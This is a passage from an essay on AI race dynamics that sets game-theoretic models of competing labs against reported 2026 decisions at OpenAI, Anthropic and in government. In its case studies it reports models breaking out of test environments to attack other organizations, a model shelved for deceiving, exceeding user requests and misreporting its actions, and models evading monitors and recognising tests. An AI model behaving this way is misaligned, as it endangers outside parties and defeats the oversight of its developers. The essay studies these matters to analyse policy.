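Here *h* is the danger of having a system of the current capability in use, *k* is the danger of each further step in capability, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Both *h* and *k* rise as AI becomes more capable. A year of safety research at the usual rate adds 1.03 to *S*, which cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. Delay gives this knowledge time to build up, but it also adds months at each dangerous level. With Gan's numbers, the extra knowledge lowers the danger more than the extra months raise it.

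Cutting research delays a company less than one might expect, because its computing power doubles every six months. Halving its research share from 50 to 25 per cent lengthens the takeoff period from 18 months to only 22.

Each company's chance of winning the prize depends on when it arrives relative to its rivals. A one-year head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5, so a company that is a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55 per cent chance of winning. A catastrophe that starts at any one of the three companies destroys the value of all three.

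When the companies race, they finish in 18 months with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Gan compares this with a rule that sets the same share of computing power for capability research at all three companies, chosen to maximize their combined payoff. The rule cuts that share to 0.06 per cent, lengthens the takeoff period to 69 months and lowers the risk to about 6 per cent. A rule that could delay arrival by at most 12 months would still lower the risk to 47 per cent.

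These figures are scenario assumptions and results calculated from them, not forecasts. The 18 months, the 75 per cent and the number of companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing companies put half their computing power into capability research, then calculates how much a head start must matter to make that choice rational. The model therefore can't show that companies are racing.

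The slow pace under the common rule also depends on patient investors, since Gan discounts future profits at only 3 per cent a year. At 9 per cent, which is closer to what shareholders usually expect, the model's formulas imply a takeoff period of 55 months and a 12 per cent risk. At 33 per cent, a rate that might suit a venture capitalist, the risk would be 33 per cent even with perfect coordination. The model also leaves out what companies earn from customers in the meantime.

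### Why the contest and the shared risk multiply each other

A racing company goes faster than the common rule would allow for two reasons. It is competing for the prize, and it gets the full benefit of its own speed but counts only a third of the hazard that its speed adds. Gan calls the second reason the hazard externality.

Suppose that a month's delay by all three companies would reduce the total hazard, added up over the takeoff period, by *V*. If only one company waits, the total falls by *V*/3. Waiting costs that company 0.25 per cent of its expected payoff because its profits arrive later, and another 2.5 per cent because it is less likely to win the prize. It therefore waits only if *V*/3 is at least 2.75 per cent, or

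*V* ≥ 3 × (0.25 + 2.5) = 8.25 per cent.

Under a common rule, nobody loses ground to a rival, so a month's delay is worthwhile if *V* is at least 0.25 per cent. The table shows what happens when one or both forces are absent. The 37 months in its second row come from putting Gan's research share into the model's formula for arrival dates.

| | *V* needed to justify a month's delay | Capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
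|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Race** | 8.25% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **Contest only** | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| **Hazard externality only** | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| **Common rule** | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

How much of the danger comes from the contest depends on which force we remove first. If we remove the contest from the race first, the risk falls from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the drop to the level under the common rule. If we remove the hazard externality first, the risk falls to 33 per cent, and removing the contest then accounts for only the remaining 39 per cent of the drop. Neither order is right, because the externality triples every private reason to hurry, including the prize. Gan averages the two shares and gets 65 per cent.

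The contest matters less if AI is less dangerous. When Gan sets the risk at full speed to 25 per cent, the average share due to the contest falls to 44 per cent, so the hazard externality accounts for slightly more. A policy that made the market less winner-takes-all would then achieve less on its own.

### One company's restraint and everyone's openness

If one of Gan's companies slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two reduce their research share only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That reduction is about 27 per cent of what the same rule would achieve if it bound all three companies. Most of it comes from the company's own restraint, since the risk would still have fallen to about 61 per cent if its rivals had not slowed at all.

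When one company shows restraint, its rivals might even speed up. Gan finds that rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down only if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what a company has without it, where *N* is the number of companies. With three companies that threshold is 3, the same value Gan assumes for the prize, so a small act of restraint has almost no effect on rivals.

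Requiring companies to do more safety work also reduces risk less without a common rule on speed. If every company had to put 25 per cent of its computing power into safety, racing companies would raise capability research to 75 per cent. The risk would fall to 53.6 per cent, compared with 4.1 per cent if the same requirement were combined with a common rule on speed. Gan therefore expects the White House's voluntary safety accord of September 2026, which does not limit speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

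Complete openness works much better in the model. If every company immediately publishes all its capability discoveries, nobody can get ahead, which ends the contest. It also removes the hazard externality, because one company's research now moves everyone's arrival date and hazard in the same proportion. A company can no longer keep the whole benefit of its speed while bearing a third of the danger, so it prefers the same slow pace as under the common rule.

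This doesn't contradict the finding by Armstrong and colleagues that information can make a race more dangerous, since the teams in their model learned how capable their rivals were without gaining the same capability. But Gan's result requires nearly perfect openness. Delaying publication or keeping some research private would again give each company a head start. The model also leaves out foreign competitors, who would have access to the published discoveries. And since Gan treats the danger as misaligned AI, the model doesn't include what criminals or terrorists might do with the discoveries.

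### When companies might slow down without a rule

In Gan's model, companies choose a research share once and keep to it. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two companies can watch each other and change speed at any time, which makes voluntary restraint much easier. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, measured as a fraction of AI's maximum speed. There is no risk until the more advanced company's technology gets ahead of safety research. A company's profits grow at rate *α* as its own technology improves and shrink at rate *β* as its rival's improves.

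The outcome depends on the hazard the companies would face if they raced:

- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), they race.
- Between (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, racing and keeping pace with safety are both stable.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, keeping pace with safety is stable and permanent racing is not, because a company that is ahead gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival doesn't.

If *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and safety advances at half the maximum speed, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1.

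When the hazard is low, both companies earn more by racing than by slowing down together, even after accounting for the risk. They therefore don't face a prisoner's dilemma, and letting them coordinate would not change what they do. The public may still be much worse off, because the companies could accept far more hazard for the sake of profit than anyone else would.

In the middle range, the companies face a trust dilemma, and secrecy can undermine restraint. If a company's new models stay hidden for some time before release, it can race in secret and build a lead before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint in this range survives only if the delay is short enough, and they suggest that outside evaluators who track internal models could help. Above the upper boundary, restraint can last no matter how long the delay is.

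The heads of two leading companies have described a trust dilemma. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if he could be sure all his rivals would join. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) begin *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask why coordination is difficult.

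*Racing to Ruin* assumes that a company that stops can never restart, and that the danger comes only from developing more advanced technology. Each company keeps going as long as a little more progress would raise its profits by a larger proportion than the hazard it adds. In one example, progress raises profits at a rate of 0.3 if two companies split the market evenly, so they stop when the hazard reaches 0.3. Competing for market share adds 0.5 to that rate for each company, so they can continue until the hazard reaches 0.8. If the hazard grows as Fudenberg and Koh assume, the technology advances more than three times as far when the companies compete for customers.

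If each company can see immediately that the other has stopped, the race always ends at or before that point. If they find out too slowly, both may race until disaster, because a company that stopped would fall behind long before its rival noticed. If each company thinks its rival is too likely never to stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If they trust each other moderately, better monitoring can at first make things worse, because each company is tempted to wait until it sees the other stop.

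More companies mean more rivals to watch, and may also change how each company divides its resources. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study companies that split limited resources between speed and safety. When more companies share the same total resources, they put a larger share into speed. Above a critical number of companies, they race even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school, Wioletta Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win. Tan uses similar reasoning to explain the "suicide region".

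Gan also finds that the chance of catastrophe rises with the number of companies racing, from 53 per cent with two to 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four or five. These figures assume that extra companies add no danger at a given speed. If each company does add danger of its own, individual companies may slow down, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more hopeful than Gan about what a single company can do. They expect rivals to slow down if a company credibly promises slower and safer development, and think that company may benefit too. In Gan's model, a company that promised to follow the common rule's pace would be better off breaking its promise. Much may depend on whether a company can bind itself, for example by letting outsiders veto a training run.

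The model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* also supports a less cynical reading of executives who call for regulation while investing billions in AI. A rule that binds every company reduces the pressure to cut safety, so a company may want one out of self-interest. Limits on computing power are less reliable because their effect depends on the number of companies. Giving each company more resources can make AI safer when there are few companies, because each can then pursue both speed and safety, but it makes AI more dangerous when the number of companies exceeds the critical number.

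### Liability, reputation and customers

Companies have reasons to invest in safety that these models mostly leave out. If an AI agent deletes a client's files, the client can sue, demand a refund and move to a competitor, and other customers will hear about it. Careful testing may therefore pay for itself if a company wants to sell to banks and hospitals.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that these pressures work best for small risks and for product accidents, in which the victims are the company's own customers, and are weakest for catastrophic accidents that harm people who aren't customers. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but his distinction doesn't depend on insurance being the remedy.

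A company's limited wealth is a large part of the problem. Suppose that a company is worth $500 billion and a safety measure would prevent a 1 per cent chance of $10 trillion in damage. The measure is worth $100 billion to society. But a court could take no more than the company has, so the measure is worth only $5 billion to the shareholders. If it cost $20 billion, they would refuse to pay for it. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof". Liability would not deter a company from risking an accident that killed everyone, because no court would be left to impose it.

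Reputation has a similar weakness. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island damaged the whole American nuclear industry, and Trout expects a comparable AI accident to hurt careful developers along with the careless one. Each company therefore bears only part of the reputational harm its carelessness causes. Safety research has the opposite problem, because a company pays for discoveries that its rivals can also use. Trout adds that a young industry full of venture-backed companies tends to attract overconfident founders, who may not respond to incentives they think will never apply to them.

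Trout's remedy is to require the leading developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a specialized insurer that they own together. The insurer would have a reason to inspect their work and pay for safety research that benefits all of them. Trout doubts that such an insurer would appear unless the law required it. Even then, it could not cover the end of civilization, so the scheme is most useful for smaller disasters, where it could compensate survivors.

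Companies therefore have a strong commercial reason to prevent everyday failures, but a weak one to prevent harms that would count as devastation in Bostrom's sense. Some work helps with both, since a method that makes a system follow instructions reliably may also make it less likely to escape control. But a company could satisfy its customers completely while knowing very little about what its system would do if it had an opportunity to seize power.

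### A few powerful companies or a great many small ones

Bostrom separates Type-2a from Type-2b mainly by whether one actor could devastate civilization alone. By this standard, Gan's companies belong in Type-2a, because each produces a third of the total hazard and on its own would create a 37 per cent chance of catastrophe. To qualify, a company needs only a system dangerous enough to cause such harm and a reason to deploy it too soon, even if it has no army or territory.

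AI could also create a Type-2b vulnerability. Thousands of businesses might each hand a few more decisions to AI systems to save money, until people could no longer regain control. No single business would have caused the loss of control, and none could have prevented it by abstaining. Bostrom suspects that a private gain of less than 1 per cent of income might tempt half the world's population into an action that is ruinous when so many take it.

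Some cases fall between the two types. If hundreds of developers could each build a system with a small chance of devastating civilization, each would have the power that Type-2a requires, but there would be so many of them that the problem would resemble pollution. In Gan's formula, with three companies, the contest adds 7.5 percentage points to the *V* needed to justify a month's delay, and the hazard externality adds 0.5. With everything else unchanged, the externality becomes the larger of the two at about 87 companies. The exact number means little, but in a crowded field the main problem is that each company ignores the harm it does to others.

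A small group of competitors is easier to manage, because a few directors might change their minds and inspectors could visit every important data centre. Companies in one country also have a government above them, which could impose Gan's common rule by ordinary law. Without such a law, companies may struggle to coordinate, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Gan thinks authorities should distinguish limits on the speed of research from agreements on prices, but does not claim that an exemption from competition law would be harmless. Critics also fear that common rules would mainly protect the profits of the companies already leading the industry.

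The semi-anarchic default condition therefore describes a race between states better than a race between companies in one country. It fits companies much better if they are in different countries, or if their government refuses to slow them down because it fears a foreign rival. In those cases, a race for profit depends on the same lack of trust between governments as a race for security.

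## What companies and governments did when speed and safety conflicted

In 2026 several AI companies had doubts about systems they were about to train, test or release, and had to decide whether to keep to their schedules. We can compare their decisions with the theories.

The Type-2a account predicts that a developer will doubt a system's safety and use it anyway for fear of a rival. A clear case of this would support the account. A developer that accepted losses from a delay while its rivals carried on would be evidence against it, but the losses are essential, since any company will wait if it loses nothing by waiting. Releasing a system that the developer sincerely believes is safe is no evidence either way, even if the belief turns out to be wrong.

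### OpenAI before and after the Hugging Face attack

The closest thing to a supporting case comes from emails in which two OpenAI employees told top executives they worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees say the company added no security measures, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which reprints a New York Times report.

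Some months later, in July, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked other organizations, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI had by then missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out.

The executives put speed ahead of safety and gave the release date as their reason, though competition may well have influenced that date. 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视* (2026), a Chinese account of the same story, reports the view of an outsider, Joshua Saxe of the company Abundant Security. He thought OpenAI's weak security was to be expected of a fast-growing laboratory more focused on beating competitors than on protecting its own infrastructure. The executives may also have believed that the test environments were sealed, in which case they did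 not knowingly endanger anyone else, but by refusing to slow down they gave up a chance to discover their mistake.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (18 August 2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for the pause: the attack, and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy. OpenAI later said that the pause had hurt it competitively.

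This is weak evidence against the Type-2a account, because the pause followed a public break-in and didn't delay products for long. By 11 September, GPT-6 Astra was out and so heavily used that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan to save computing power (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). A company that short of chips loses less by pausing a training run, because it can use the chips to serve customers.

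OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence. The company had planned to launch the model in October, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked for without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). It did worse than the model it was meant to replace on two tests, one of staying within authorized limits and one of reporting its own actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). OpenAI therefore held back a model it doubted, even though the race was close and the model was expected to be much better at working without human help.

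The commercial cost was limited here too. Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra and two other GPT-6 models that same month, so it had new products to sell. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, but that release is not evidence either way unless OpenAI turns out to have had serious doubts about that model as well. The cancellation also applied only to release, so OpenAI's own staff may have continued to use GPT-6.1.

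### Anthropic's promises and delays

In February Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the organizers of a November statement calling the company unsafe criticize it for this. Anthropic didn't deploy any AI by changing its policy, so the change isn't in itself a Type-2a case. But a promise to pause unilaterally matters most when rivals keep going, and a company that expects them to has an obvious reason to withdraw it.

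Anthropic also set itself safety targets that month. One was to become at least as good as the outside hackers it pays at bypassing the filters that stop its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons. A company can meet a target like that without slowing down, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this one in October, almost three months early.

In November Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), said that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had, and that no incident had prompted the decision. A six-week delay would halve a three-month lead, and Amodei called it "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months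 apart.

However, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports an AI Futures Project estimate that Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, or 5 to 7 per cent of the six weeks. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Much of Anthropic's progress is unaffected because it is delaying one training run while the rest of its research continues.

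If the estimate is right, Anthropic has given up very little of its position in the race, so the delay is weak evidence of what it would do if caution meant losing its lead. The six weeks may still improve safety. They were mainly meant to give the company time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy it, and it makes sense to have that protection in place before the weights exist.

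One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and was moving on to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that if Anthropic were using the delay as cover, someone at the company would probably reveal it.

Amodei has described other delays that may have cost more. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models because its filters against misuse weren't good enough. It also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The second decision is more relevant to Type-2a because it restricted a system the company could already use to speed up its work.

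Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security, after moving dozens in recent months. This may slow the company more than the six weeks will, because those employees can no longer work on the next model's capabilities.

### Models that stay inside the company

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees of the two companies no longer think their strongest internal models can be released safely. The companies reportedly have models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to contain or control them in internal tests. Some staff think they can fix the problem, while others want to stop training. They are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

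Keeping a model inside the company would protect the public from customers who might misuse it. But relying on it internally still counts as deployment, and Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. If a company judged a model too dangerous to release and then relied on it to keep up with a rival, that would be a clear Type-2a case. The Axios report shows that staff are discussing a policy that could lead to this, but not that either company has done it.

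Under a new waiting period, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds this almost laughably short. If AI were to escape human control after six more generations of Claude models, he reasons, the waits would gain at most 84 days.

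Lifland's figures are even lower. If Anthropic kept to the 14 days throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Lifland still thinks the rule is worth having, partly as practice.

Anthropic will wait 14 days on its own, but its chief executive, Amodei, proposes a law that would make every frontier company wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland's model suggests that the longer wait would delay the first of the two milestones by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Models of racing companies would lead us to expect a company to accept a shorter wait alone than it recommends for everyone. But Anthropic describes the 14 days as an experiment, and it may have chosen a short period to find out how well the rule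 works.

### How well can developers check a system?

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it, or have another AI read it, for signs of bad intentions. In December the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that this kind of monitoring is getting less reliable. Frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. They are also better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When the institute told models to escape from weak simulated test environments, recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. It concluded that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

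These tests measure what models can do when told to. They don't show that models hide their intentions unprompted, but they make that harder to rule out. A developer that sees nothing suspicious in a model's reasoning has less reason for confidence than it would with an older model.

Companies would like to make a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough to use. The term comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on the day it confirmed it was shelving GPT-6.1, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". OpenAI thinks any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for successful behaviour) should continue only with structured safety documents. It accepts that these documents will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation,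 because new and complex behaviour appears at each level of capability.

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic concludes that its models are very unlikely to have a severe and pervasive misalignment that the company has failed to notice. It gives four arguments, based on its experience with earlier models, its experience with adversarially designed training, how it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. Each argument on its own supports a weaker conclusion, either "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

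Several moderately strong arguments can add up to a strong one only if they don't all fail for the same reason. For example, they could all fail if models recognize tests and behave well in them, which could mislead Anthropic about its earlier models as well as its current ones. In the report's limitations, Anthropic says this awareness may be more common than it believes. If a pervasive misalignment did go unnoticed, Anthropic thinks its other safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

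GPT-6.1 shows that tests can catch a badly behaved model, but developers also rely on containing and monitoring their systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes sandboxes during research, then alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use. If models are getting harder to monitor, this second safeguard is getting weaker too.

The uncertainty makes Type-2a behaviour hard to recognize. Nobody has agreed how much evidence is enough, so a company in a hurry can decide, perhaps sincerely, that its existing evidence is adequate, and may never have to overrule its doubts.

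### How insiders describe the pressure

In July employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which has 1,386 signatures. They wrote that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing it. A comment published with the letter adds that this would work only if done internationally, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

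The signatories described a trust dilemma, or perhaps a prisoner's dilemma. Their testimony is more credible because they know the companies from inside and many probably own shares that a slowdown could make less valuable. But they asked for the option to slow down later, and they risked little by signing.

Altman raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rival laboratories at an OpenAI staff meeting in September. When Amodei called for a slowdown the same month, Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed within a day. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells chips to all the competing laboratories, had spoken against the idea two days earlier (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*).

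In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" but rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. He also admits that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry more effectively if it leads, but that its lead speeds everyone up. He wants a law that would let the government block dangerous training runs as well as releases. According to Johnson, he prefers such blocks to limits on computing power for research because blocks reward companies for making their systems safer.

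On the same day, OpenAI published a proposal by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. OpenAI argues that a laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The company wants the first check to measure how well people can monitor a model. If the UK AI Security Institute is right about the trend, a strict version of that check might stop companies quite soon, but OpenAI has not yet said where the threshold should be or how a model would pass.

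Both companies say they would accept more restraint together than alone. Häggström replies that someone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever others do. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, defends Anthropic using hypothetical odds. He argues that if AI has an 80 per cent chance of going well when Anthropic develops it quickly and a 60 per cent chance when anyone else does, stopping alone would lower the chance of a good outcome.

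The calculation leaves out Anthropic's effect on the race. If Anthropic has an even chance of finishing first, staying in raises the overall odds of a good outcome from 60 to 70 per cent. But if the extra competition makes every company hurry, and this lowers the odds of a good outcome by more than 10 percentage points whichever company wins, Anthropic would make the world safer by dropping out. Amodei believes that his company's influence on safety standards outweighs this effect, but nobody has a good way to measure either.

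### Washington and Beijing

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that it sets out for companies with frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems.
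2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees all of this.

The accord creates no new legal requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Amodei signed it but called it only "a start", while Sacks treated the matter as largely settled.

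If the companies keep their word, outside evaluators may catch failures like the ones at OpenAI sooner. But the accord doesn't limit speed, as Gan points out. Trump's government left the pace to the companies even though it had just seen AI models break into real organizations. Fear of China may explain this, given what the president and his officials were saying about winning, but a general dislike of regulation would explain it just as well.

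The government can act forcefully when it wants to. Parekh writes that in June it took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days and then restricted OpenAI's. It probably would not have done that to its leading companies if it cared only about speed.

Relations with China were similarly mixed. In a note to his November essay, Amodei applauds the White House for taking steps, around the time of a state visit in September, towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But by 2 October Trump had turned down calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). A hotline could keep an accident from turning into a war, but it wouldn't show either government how quickly or carefully the other was developing AI.

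China, which had criticized Amodei's call for a slowdown, proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, and the commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. A government might want such controls because it was racing or because it was worried about dangerous technology spreading. The proposal is not evidence of what Chinese developers do when they doubt a system.

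Lifland thinks Amodei relies too little on international coordination. He believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate. If China proved determined to race, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

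### Which decisions become public

Companies have good reason to announce a delay and to keep quiet about a shortcut. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened after it announced the six-week delay, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). The company had gone public earlier that month. One morning's price is weak evidence of what investors thought of the decision, but it does not suggest that they saw the delay as a serious loss.

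Leaks only partly correct this bias. Journalists revealed the OpenAI emails after the company's models had attacked other organizations. A similar exchange that led to no accident would have attracted much less interest, so we can't tell how common such exchanges are. Leaks can also reveal restraint. OpenAI didn't confirm that it had shelved GPT-6.1 until The Wall Street Journal reported it, and companies may have quietly abandoned other models. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI should eventually give outsiders a better idea of how common both such exchanges and such restraint are.

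None of these decisions clearly involved a decisive strategic advantage. GPT-6.1 was an upgrade to a product already on sale, and the six-week delay affected a lead of a few months. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post trusts Amodei not to fake a pause now, because doing so would lose him people's trust for very little gain, but is less sure what he would do if superintelligence were only months away. Restraint over an ordinary product is therefore weak evidence that a developer would hold back when a decisive advantage was at stake.

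Rushing an ordinary product is more informative, because if executives will dismiss a warning to meet a release date, they may not need the prospect of world domination to take a dangerous risk. They might be more careful with a system they knew could cause a catastrophe, but the employees warned that poor monitoring would keep the company from knowing what its models could do.
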